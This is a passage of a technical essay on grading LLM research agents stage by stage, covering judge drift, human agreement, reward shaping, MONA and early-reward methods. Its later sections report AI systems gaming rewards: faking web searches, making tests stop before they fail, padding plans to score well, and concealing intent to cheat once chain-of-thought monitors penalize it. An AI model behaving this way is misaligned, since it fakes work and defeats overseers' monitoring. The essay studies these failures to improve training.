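Nine people is a small sample, but a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that people added and refined criteria after reading outputs. It raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were only reacting to those particular outputs. If the council added its new criterion because of one odd report, that criterion may not belong in the rubric for every future report. Standards can also get worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded over several rounds merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface features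 such as length and the number of references.

### What each check can detect

A trainer can look for drift in four ways, none of which covers every source.

| Check | Criteria change | Judge changes | Trajectories lengthen | People revise what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade old trajectories | yes | yes | no | no |
| Report permanent and replaced criteria separately | yes | no | no | no |
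| Use an outside benchmark | indirectly | indirectly | indirectly | no |
| Compare with human grades by stage | no | yes | yes | only if people regrade old work |

A benchmark detects drift indirectly, since it may disagree with the training score but doesn't show why. Comparing a judge's grades with human grades can miss a change of criteria, because a person and a judge who both use the new rubric may agree perfectly even though the score now measures something else.

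### Regrading old trajectories

The first check is to save a set of trajectories and regrade them whenever the rubric or the judge changes. Because the trajectories stay the same, any change in their average score beyond the judge's normal variation must come from the grading.

This makes it possible to split a change in the training score into two parts. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ and $S_{\text{new}}$ be the scores under the old and new rubrics. Then

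$$S_{\text{new}}(\text{later}) - S_{\text{old}}(\text{early}) = \big[S_{\text{new}}(\text{later}) - S_{\text{new}}(\text{early})\big] + \big[S_{\text{new}}(\text{early}) - S_{\text{old}}(\text{early})\big]$$

The first bracket is the agent's improvement under the new rubric, and the second is the drift. In the first example, the improvement is 0.5 and the drift is −0.5, so the reported change is zero. In the reverse example, the improvement is zero and the drift is 0.3.

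In the first example, the improvement is smaller under the old rubric (0.3) than under the new one (0.5) because the two rubrics cover different things. The new rubric may also favor the later agent, since a judge that writes criteria by comparing recent attempts will tend to choose things that recent agents do. Reporting both figures is safest.

If the rubric and the judge change at the same time, the trainer can regrade the set with the new rubric and the old judge, then again with the new judge. This requires access to the old judge, which a provider may withdraw. A trainer can keep a copy of an open-weight judge.

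The set should contain both good and bad work. A set of only good proposals would have made Gemma 4 look uniformly more lenient than Gemma 3. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 judge calls before each change of version, and they found that about 24 varied items can be enough if the judge is working properly. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on a much larger set, so the small set got the direction right but underestimated the size of the difference.

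Smaller changes in a judge's grading take more regrading to detect. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated continuous monitoring with chatbot responses and summaries that people had already graded. Partway through, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved the average grade on each criterion by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 saved items and one regrading for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 saved items and one regrading for every five new items, it detected the change in all the runs on chatbot responses and 83% of those on summaries, typically after about 500 new items.

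Frequent checks can also cause false alarms. Running an ordinary significance test after every new grade, which Li describes as standard practice, raised an alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so a trainer who checks at every update needs a statistical method that accounts for repeated testing.

Regrading old trajectories won't show how well the judge grades longer ones. A trainer can add recent trajectories, but someone has to grade them by hand to check the judge. Old human grades can also go out of date. If the council now expects reports to cover retraining, agreement with last year's grades no longer shows that the judge is applying the council's current standard.

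### Permanent criteria and outside benchmarks

The second check is to report scores on permanent and replaced criteria separately. In the first example, criteria 6–10 are in both rubrics, and the agent's score on them rises from 0 to 3 out of 5. The trainer can see this improvement in the log without regrading anything. In the reverse example, the score on the permanent criteria stays at 5 out of 5, so the rise in the total must come from the replacements.

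In RubricEM, this check works only for Answer, the one stage with permanent criteria. The software keeps at most three replaceable criteria for Plan and two each for Research and Review. The Research score on a question may therefore depend on two criteria, and both could be different the next time the question comes up. A few permanent criteria for each early stage would help here too. They would be better for measurement if they were left out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the agent to satisfy their exact wording.

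Scores on permanent criteria aren't enough to tell whether the judge has changed. If the judge becomes stricter, the agent's scores on these criteria will fall, just as they would if the agent had become worse. Regrading old trajectories can show which happened.

A third check is to test the agent on an outside benchmark that played no part in training. Li and colleagues grade their finished agent with each benchmark's own criteria, which they keep separate from the training rewards and never show to the agent. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert-written rubrics. Its score rose by 15.5 points on other prompts from their own collection, and by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two instruction-following benchmarks from other researchers, so it had learned something useful beyond their own rubrics. We can't say how much of the 15.5 points is specific to those rubrics,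 because points may be harder to gain on one benchmark than on another.

If the training score rises but the benchmark score doesn't, the evaluation may have drifted, the agent may have learned to exploit the training rubric, or the benchmark may cover different skills. Most benchmarks for research agents grade only the final report, so they are little help in detecting drift in Plan scores. If a benchmark uses a model as its judge, that model also needs to stay fixed.

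### Human grades for each stage

The fourth check is to have people grade a sample of recent trajectories and compare their grades with the judge's, separately for each stage. The comparison is fair only if the human graders and the judge have the same information. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts graded 100 attempts by tool-using agents, using the same material as the judge and without seeing its verdicts.

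Several other projects report how often their judges agree with people. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow written instructions for a skill, while *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents that operate phones. *ProMemAgent* (2026) is about assistants that offer help without being asked, and *ParaAgent* (2026) uses its judge as a reward for training an agent to use tools.

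| Project | What people graded | Agreement with the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | 941 decisions on 50 tasks | 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| *iPrefBench* | Criteria in 100 attempts | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| *ProMemAgent* | Sampled responses | 95.3%, or about 90% with another judge | – |
| *ParaAgent* | 100 attempts, on three qualities | 89%, 83% and 81% | – |
| *iOSWorld* | 128 attempts | – | at least 0.64 for each person |

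Most of these figures are high, and in *ProMemAgent* the usual judge agreed with people slightly more often than the two people agreed with each other (93.9%). But small error rates add up over a rubric. If a judge agrees with a person on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, all ten verdicts on a ten-criterion rubric will match only about 60% of the time. The agents in these projects also mostly did tasks with fairly concrete results. Research reports are harder to grade, and the judges that *Autorubric* compared on them agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.53.

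Agreement between language-model judges doesn't rule out drift. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that their scores may match each other while moving away from human judgment, for example because the judges all rate fluent writing above accurate writing.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why human grades need to be broken down. It divides each of 305 computer tasks into about nine subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. People read whole trajectories and answered four questions about each step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. The table shows how closely a second person and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original answers. The measure is macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" equally so that a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

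| Question about the step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 67.8 | 94.3 |

With maximum reasoning, the judge was almost as good as people at identifying which subgoal a step was for and whether the step completed it. It was much worse at judging feasibility and progress. People also find these harder to judge, and may reasonably disagree about whether a step makes progress if it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

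The last two columns also show that drift can occur when only a setting changes. Setting reasoning to its maximum raises the average of the four scores from 74.8 to 82.0 but makes judgments of feasibility worse. A trainer who looked only at the average would conclude that every grade had become more reliable.

The judge read about 145,000 tokens for each task, far beyond the length at which the judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning* began to fail. A long trajectory therefore doesn't always make a judge unreliable. But the two tests used different tasks and judges, so they don't show how much newer models have improved.

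All these measurements come from one point in time. A trainer needs to repeat the comparison during training, because a judge that is accurate on trajectories from update 100 may not be accurate on those from update 1,000. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that training with more accurate judges produced better agents, so a loss of accuracy could affect the agent as well as the record of its progress.

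Graders should also regrade some old trajectories without seeing their earlier grades. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used human ratings from one period to tune a system that proposes research ideas, then collected new ratings in a second period. It corrected for changes in the raters' standards before comparing the ideas rated in the two periods. Without that correction, stricter raters could have made better ideas look worse.

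### Hiding the final answer

A judge that has read an excellent report may grade the plan behind it too generously. This is a form of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the grades for separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence in human raters back to 1920 and notes that language models show related effects.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with experts who graded students' math solutions. The judges tended to be generous when a solution seemed plausible or reached the right answer. In two of the paper's examples, the judge identified the student's main error but still gave too many points.

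The halo effect can cause drift in stage scores. If the agent learns to write better reports but its plans stay the same, the Plan score may still rise. Regrading old trajectories won't reveal this, because each old plan is still followed by its old report.

In the test mentioned earlier, when Li and colleagues hid the final answer from their judge, about 90% of its grades for the first three stages stayed the same (90.5% for Plan and 89.6% for both Research and Review). The correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.88 overall. The trajectories came from updates 100, 500 and 1,000.

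Each grade is 0, 1 or 2, so if all the changed grades had moved by one point in the same direction, the average score would have changed by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The visible answer therefore can't explain a large rise in the Plan score, such as from 0.6 to 0.8, but it could explain a small one.

Some of the changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, since even the judge in *SkillForgeBench* changed 3.3% of its decisions between two runs on the same attempts. If the halo effect caused the others, grades should go up when a good answer is visible and down when a bad one is. Li and colleagues don't report whether grades went up or down, or whether the changes became more common later in training.

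Their test also leaves some later work visible. When the judge grades the plan, it can still read the searches and the Review, which contains an outline of the report. These may indicate how good the answer will be. A stricter test would end the text right after the stage being graded. *Counsel* (2026) does this for individual steps, giving the judge only the information the agent had when it took the step.

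Grading every stage this way would take four judge calls for each attempt instead of one, but a trainer could detect drift by grading only a sample of attempts from several points in training. If the Plan score rises when the judge can see the whole attempt but stays flat when it can see only the plan, the agent's planning probably hasn't improved.

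## Keeping stage criteria consistent with the final goal

Stage scores can favor the attempt that serves the user worse. In the two-attempt example used earlier to explain stage returns, attempt A's stage scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4) add up to 2.7, while attempt B's (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) add up to 2.2. But B produced the better report, which is all the council will read.

Stage returns don't remove this conflict. With Li and colleagues' weights, the return is 1.90 for A's plan and 1.52 for B's, so the update reinforces A's plan. Even if A's report had scored zero, the return for A's plan would be 1.58, which is still higher than B's, so the update would still reinforce it.

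This may be the right lesson if A's plan covered winter range, charging and the depot's power supply, and the agent found good evidence on all three but then wrote a muddled report. Discouraging the plan would then punish the wrong stage. But if the plan was only long and tidy, and most of its items concerned national energy policy, which doesn't help the council choose buses, then the judge was wrong to give it 0.9, and training will produce more plans like it.

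The scores look the same in both cases. The agent could run each plan many times to tell the cases apart, but that takes a lot of compute, so several methods try to limit the harm from wrong stage scores without identifying which ones are wrong.

### Potential-based shaping

This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving toward its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

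Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in potential. When the agent moves from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it gets an extra reward of

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the attempt has three steps, the extra rewards add up to

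$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. With *T* steps and any discount, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end of every attempt is zero, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. All attempts at the same question start from the same state, so the extra rewards change their totals by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. A cyclist that returns to its starting point gains no net extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of extra reward based on state transitions can guarantee that the best policy stays the same in every environment.

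For the bus question, the potential could be a judge's forecast of the report's final score. The forecasts below are invented. Both attempts start with a forecast of 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Stage | Forecast after the stage, A | Reward, A | Forecast after the stage, B | Reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Research | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Review | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
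| Answer | – | −0.2 | – | +0.1 |
| Total | | −0.1 | | +0.2 |

The reward for the Answer stage is the report's actual score minus the last forecast, which for A is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The two reports' total rewards differ by 0.3, the same as their actual scores. If the judge had liked A's plan more and raised its forecast to 0.9, the plan would have earned 0.1 more and the research 0.1 less, so A's total would not change.

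Raw stage scores have no such subtraction, so a high plan score stays in the total. A trainer could give the Answer score more weight, but in this example B would come out ahead only if that score counted more than 2.67 times as much as each of the others. The threshold would rise to 3.33 if A's research had scored 1.0, and no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the judge's opinion of a plan does not affect the plan's return if all later rewards count in full. The return for a stage is then the report's score minus the forecast at the start of that stage. For Plan, this is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for A and 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 for B, so the update discourages A's plan, just as an outcome reward would. If the plan was good and the writing failed, the agent has to learn this from the average of many attempts.

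The forecasts do help with the later stages, where some agents start in a better position than others. The research return is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for A and 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 for B, so each agent's work after planning is measured against what its plan made likely.

A trainer who wants a good plan to earn credit immediately can give later rewards less weight, but the guarantee then no longer holds. With Li and colleagues' weights, the plan returns in the table would be 0.04 for A and 0.08 for B. Raising the forecast for A's plan to 0.9 would increase A's return to 0.10, above B's, even though neither report had changed.

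Even with full weights, shaping protects only the final score. For the council's question, that score is a judge's grade for the report, and shaping does not correct any mistakes in that grade.

### ARCO's sum rule

As a related safeguard, ARCO requires the step scores in an attempt to add up to the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a failed attempt can't earn a high total through impressive searches.

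Suppose an agent has to find the year Sergei Tokarev's university was founded. It searches for his university, but then looks up the founding year of a different one and answers with that year. The table shows two made-up ways to divide the outcome score of 0 among the steps. A step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Tian and colleagues then subtract the average credit of steps in the same position in other attempts, but the table omits this subtraction.

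| Step | Score, first division | Credit | Score, second division | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for Tokarev's university | +0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Looks up the wrong university | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gives the wrong year | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 0 | | 0 | |

The first division is sensible, while the second gives positive credit to both mistakes. Both satisfy the rule perfectly.

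The first search has a credit of 0 in both cases. When the rule holds exactly, the first step's credit equals the outcome, so the rubric doesn't affect it. This matches the result for shaping because the sum of the scores so far acts as a potential, and the credit for a step is the outcome minus that sum.

In practice, the total of the step scores matches the outcome only approximately. The rubric model has to score each step without any information about whether the final answer will be correct. Training then penalizes it by the square of the difference between the total score and the outcome, so a failed attempt (outcome 0) with a total of 0.3 adds a penalty of only 0.09. Once the agent learns from the step scores alone, a wrong answer that looks right can earn a reward until the rubric model learns to score it lower.

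Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest that the rule holds only loosely on new questions. On average, the final answer scored 0.33 to 0.44 points higher in correct attempts than in wrong ones, while each search scored only 0.03 to 0.08 points higher. Even with the maximum number of searches, these differences add up to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, less than the full point required for the rule to hold exactly. This calculation is rough because correct and wrong attempts may differ in length. Tian and colleagues suggest discounting the scores by position to move more of the signal from the final answer to the searches.

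The rule also changes what a score means. In the examples used to train the rubric model, GPT-5.4 was given the outcome of each attempt and had to make the scores add up to it. Its instructions describe the scores as "decomposition credits, not standalone quality labels". Credit for an excellent search in a failed attempt must therefore be offset by a matching penalty elsewhere, even if no other step was particularly bad.

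The rule needs a checkable outcome, which the council task lacks. A trainer could use the judge's grade for the report instead. The simplest way to make the stage scores add up to that grade is to subtract 0.575 from each of A's scores, for a total of 0.4, and 0.375 from each of B's, for a total of 0.7. But each plan's return then equals the report's grade too, so A's good plan again gets a lower return than B's plan.

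### Li and colleagues' theorem on judge error

Li and colleagues accept some risk from wrong stage scores in return for more information. Their second theorem gives a condition under which this is worthwhile. It compares three versions of the training signal for stage *k*, in slightly changed notation:

$$g_k^{\text{ideal}} = \sum_{j=k}^{4}\lambda_{k,j}\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k\, y_j], \qquad g_k^{\text{stage}} = \sum_{j=k}^{4}\lambda_{k,j}\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k\, s_j], \qquad g_k^{\text{answer}} = \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_k\, s_4]$$

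Here $\Gamma_k$ is the change to the model that would make the text of stage *k* more likely, $y_j$ is the true quality of stage *j*, $s_j$ is the judge's score for that stage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts. The ideal signal uses true quality. The stage signal uses the judge's scores in the same way, and the answer signal uses only the score for the report.

Two quantities decide which signal is closer to the ideal. The first, $M_k$, is the information that an answer-only reward omits. It is the distance between the ideal signal and the signal from the report's true quality alone. The second, $\epsilon_{k,j}$, is a limit on how far the judge's errors about stage *j* can push the training of stage *k* in a wrong direction. Stage credit is closer to the ideal if

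$$\sum_{j=k}^{4}\lambda_{k,j}\,\epsilon_{k,j} + \epsilon_{k,4} < M_k$$

If the judge's error limit is the same for every stage, Li and colleagues' weights make the left side of the condition 3.8 times that limit for Plan, 3.2 times for Research and 2.8 times for Review. The condition is hardest to meet for Plan because its return includes the judge's errors about all four stages. For Answer, the two signals are identical.

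The proof assumes that the judge's errors have such limits and that the environment doesn't change as the model learns. It applies to raw returns, whereas the method divides them by their standard deviation and limits the size of each update. It also deals only with averages, so judge errors that are random and unrelated to what the agent writes cancel out. The errors that matter are those the agent can influence, for example by writing longer plans.

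More importantly, the theorem's ideal signal is the weighted sum of true stage scores, not the final goal. If A's plan is good by the Plan criteria, reinforcing it counts as correct under the theorem, even if such plans don't lead to good reports. As the stage criteria move further from the final goal, $M_k$ grows and stage credit meets the condition more easily.

The same inequalities also bound the distance from the final-answer target, the signal that the report's true quality would give. An answer-only reward is at most $\epsilon_{k,4}$ away from this target. Stage credit is at least $M_k - \sum_j \lambda_{k,j}\epsilon_{k,j}$ away, which is more than $\epsilon_{k,4}$ under the theorem's condition. So whenever the theorem shows that stage credit is closer to the stage-weighted target, an answer-only reward is closer to the final-answer target.

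This doesn't make stage credit a bad idea. Part of the distance may be a difference in the size of the signal rather than its direction. Stage scores may also help an agent learn from a limited number of attempts, which can't be inferred from a statement about averages. But the theorem is no reason to think that stage criteria serve the council, since that depends on whether good scores early in an attempt make a good result more likely.

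### Whether grades given midway forecast the result

The most direct test comes from programming, where the final result is known. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) graded unfinished attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), a model writes one weighted rubric for a group of attempts at the same problem. A judge then scores each attempt on every criterion and must cite evidence from the work so far. The judge doesn't see the later steps or the final test results.

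In the first experiment, the grades determined which attempts the agent continued. Every 20 steps, the agent produced eight continuations from the most promising attempts, and the judge ranked them. The agent then finished the top-ranked one. To write better rubrics, the model could look up lessons from other problems with known results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two agents.

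| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random from eight finished attempts | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| By the best rival method, from eight finished attempts | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| By CER after 20 steps | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| By CER after 40 steps | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| By CER after 60 steps | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| By a perfect judge, from eight finished attempts | 76.2 | 78.6 |

Grades given after only 20 steps did much better than chance. Some of the later gains come from continuing the best attempts, which the rival methods didn't do. Some attempts had also finished before the cutoff, so the judge wasn't forecasting their outcomes. At 20 steps, all the attempts were still unfinished on 453 problems for Nemotron and 386 for Qwen. On those problems, CER scored 62.9% with Nemotron and 63.7% with Qwen, compared with 61.1% and 64.8% for the rival rubric method. This is a good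 result because the rival's judge had read the finished attempts.

Yao and colleagues suggest that early grades work here because the agents rarely gave up a wrong initial diagnosis of a bug, though they often recovered from small mistakes, such as opening the wrong file.

The second experiment used the grades as a training reward. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rubrics for the training problems by comparing earlier attempts that had passed the tests with ones that had failed. A program then adjusted the weights of the criteria to match those results. During training, each attempt stopped after 40 steps, and a cheaper model graded it against the rubric. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen 3.5 9B solved, averaged over three divisions of the benchmark.

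| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 |
| Final test results, all steps | 49.7 |
| Final test results, first 40 steps only | 49.8 |
| CER grades, first 40 steps only | 51.6 |

CER also used about half as many tokens during training, not counting the work of preparing the rubrics. Its lead of 1.9 points is small, and the published margins of error (about one point each) don't include the variation between training runs. Each run had only 250 training problems, and the agents trained on test results soon stopped improving. Still, an agent became better at finishing tasks without ever being rewarded for finishing one, so grading unfinished work can improve final results.

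The individual grades were much less accurate than this suggests. Yao and colleagues compared 21,938 pairs of attempts with different test results and found that the rubric scored the better attempt higher in only 60.9% of them, counting ties as errors.

Even a judge that knew each unfinished attempt's exact chance of success would also get many pairs wrong. Suppose one attempt has a 70% chance and another has a 50% chance. The first succeeds and the second fails 35% of the time, and the reverse happens 15% of the time, so the judge would be right in only 70% of the pairs with different results. Finishing an attempt once shows only whether it succeeded that time, so Yao and colleagues don't report a direct measure of forecasting accuracy.

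Training can tolerate many wrong grades if the errors are random. Each update combined 16 groups of attempts, and averaging over them reduces random error by a factor of four. But larger batches don't reduce systematic errors, as Yao and colleagues warn. Measuring a judge's accuracy on pairs can't rule out these errors, because a judge could be right 70% of the time and still prefer longer plans in nearly all of the pairs it gets wrong.

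These results don't transfer directly to the bus question. The training rubrics were written and weighted using test results, and the council's question has none. A researcher can also recover from a poor start more easily than these programming agents did, for example by finding a warning about winter range in a late search. A trainer could run a similar check by grading plans, having the agent finish all the attempts, and asking experts to grade the reports. If the plan scores don't predict the experts' grades, the Plan criteria need to change.

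### How agents exploit stage criteria

A stage score that predicts the final result well at first may predict it less well once an agent trains on that score. Before training, thorough plans may accompany good reports because careful agents write both. Once thorough plans earn a reward, the agent can learn to write plans that look thorough without becoming more careful.

With Li and colleagues' weights, a change that raises the plan's score by 0.1 also raises the total score unless it lowers the report's score by more than 0.125, assuming the other two scores stay the same.

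Agents have exploited rewards for intermediate work in several ways. Shao and colleagues' agent could make its citations look accurate by copying from sources word for word, and the models in Xie and colleagues' comparison learned to recheck their solutions endlessly. In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* that a training error had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to do sums in the browser while behaving as if it had searched. A criterion such as "runs at least five searches" would create the same incentive by design.

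Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute some of this to adding up scores. They trained models on mathematics problems using a score for each step, and the models learned to write the kinds of steps that scored well without solving the problem. Training collapsed early when the return for a step was the sum of the scores from that step onward, and was much more stable when the return was the lowest of those scores.

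With the lowest remaining score as the return, the two bus attempts look like this:

| Stage | Return, A | Return, B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Research | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Review | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answer | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Under this rule, A's impressive plan no longer makes up for its poor report. But the two plans now get the same return, although one scored 0.9 and the other 0.4, so a plan that is actually good loses its extra credit along with one that only looks good. A single wrong verdict also matters more, because one unfairly low score limits the returns for every earlier stage.

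Better criteria can reduce the temptation without changing the scoring formula. If a judge gives credit only for searches whose results the report uses, agents gain nothing from unnecessary searches. ARBOR's test, which retires criteria that correlate negatively with correct answers, can remove a criterion that agents have learned to exploit, provided there is a reliable final score to compare it with. A gate on the report's conclusion can limit the total score an agent gets from early work that looks good, but none of these methods helps if the judge misreads the report.

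Tian and colleagues point out that the rubric model in ARCO could also cheat by filling its criteria with meaningless text that happens to produce convenient totals. They therefore penalize it for drifting too far from the wording it learned at the start. This keeps the criteria readable but doesn't guarantee that they are good.

### Withholding later rewards

Passing later scores back to earlier stages corrects some bad plans, but it also lets agents exploit the criteria across several stages. Suppose the Review criteria reward an agent for finding evidence on every item in its planning rubric. This is easiest for the agent with the shortest rubric. Since 0.6 of the Review score goes back to Plan, training also reinforces the decision to write a short rubric. Each stage looks reasonable when the judge reads it separately.

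Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to prevent this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer grades each step by how useful it expects the step to be, and the step's reward doesn't depend on what happens later. The agent has no reason to set up an easy reward for itself later, because the step that set it up wouldn't receive any of that reward.

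In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for the tests depended on the overseer's opinion of them rather than on whether the code later passed, and the model didn't learn to do this.

In Li and colleagues' notation, MONA sets every weight on a later stage to zero. The returns for the two bus plans are then 0.9 and 0.4, whatever the quality of the reports that follow. The trainer loses the information that later events provide, so the reward can't correct a judge that overrates tidy plans. The agent also gets no credit when an unusual plan leads to excellent evidence, unless the judge scored the plan highly in advance.

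The choice of weights is therefore a choice between errors.

| Later scores in the plan's return | Plan that only looks good | Plan that makes later criteria easy | Good plan, bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MONA) | Reinforced until the judge improves | Gains nothing from the later marks | Reinforced |
| Some (Li and colleagues) | Partly corrected | Partly rewarded | Often reinforced |
| Only the report's score | Corrected on average | Rewarded only if the report scores well | Discouraged in that attempt |

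Setting the weights to zero isn't enough if the halo effect lets a good report raise the judge's grade for the plan behind it. To follow MONA, the judge would have to grade each stage without reading anything that comes after it. Li and colleagues' test with hidden answers suggests that this effect is small with their judge, but it could grow if the agent learned to exploit it.

CER falls between these positions. The agent's reward stops at step 40, so it can earn no reward from anything it arranges for later, but it can still plan ahead within those 40 steps. The rubrics contain some information about consequences, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them after seeing which earlier attempts had succeeded. For the council's agent, a trainer could do something similar by using experts' grades for finished reports to revise the Plan criteria every few weeks, while keeping those grades out of the reward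 for any individual plan. The agent could then exploit a bad criterion for only a few weeks.

### Grading written plans and reasoning

A judge sees only the plan that an agent writes down, and an agent rewarded for its written plans may start writing them to get a higher score. The main evidence concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests stop before they could fail. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. A weaker model detected 95% of the cheating when it was given this reasoning, and 60% when it was given only the model's actions.

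The researchers then penalized the model whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model stopped writing about cheating but still cheated much of the time, and the monitor could no longer catch most of it.

As of September 2026, OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders. The agent then gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good, so people can still check the reasoning for problems.

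Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not protect it completely, because models can learn to disguise their reasoning even when the grader sees only the output, as Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. One cause is that a model that learns to write acceptable answers may start to write its reasoning in the same style. Another is that harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so training reinforces both. Stage returns could also reinforce harmless-looking reasoning, because they reinforce the text of early stages based on later scores.

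Grading a plan is more defensible than grading private reasoning because the agent uses the plan in later stages. If an agent writes an impressive plan and then ignores it, the judge can see that its later searches don't match the plan. An agent can't disguise its searches as easily as its thoughts, because it needs the results to write the report.

Without grades for its plans, the agent would have to learn planning from the report's score alone, which is a weak signal when execution is unreliable. The council would also benefit from readable plans, because it could correct one before the agent spends an hour on research.

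The boundary between a plan and private reasoning is sometimes unclear. Li and colleagues' judge counts the agent's free thinking before the plan as part of the Plan stage. A more cautious design would show the judge the plan and the searches but not the free thinking. ARCO avoids the problem because its agent writes only a one-line search or answer at each step, which leaves no written reasoning to grade.

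The wording of a criterion also matters because an agent can meet "Considers whether the evidence might be wrong" just by writing a sentence, whereas "Looks for an independent source after finding a manufacturer's figure" requires an action. A trainer can check whether better Plan scores reflect better planning by comparing searches from different points in training. If more plans include a search for independent range tests but the agents run such searches no more often than before, the agents have learned to write plans that score better without planning better.
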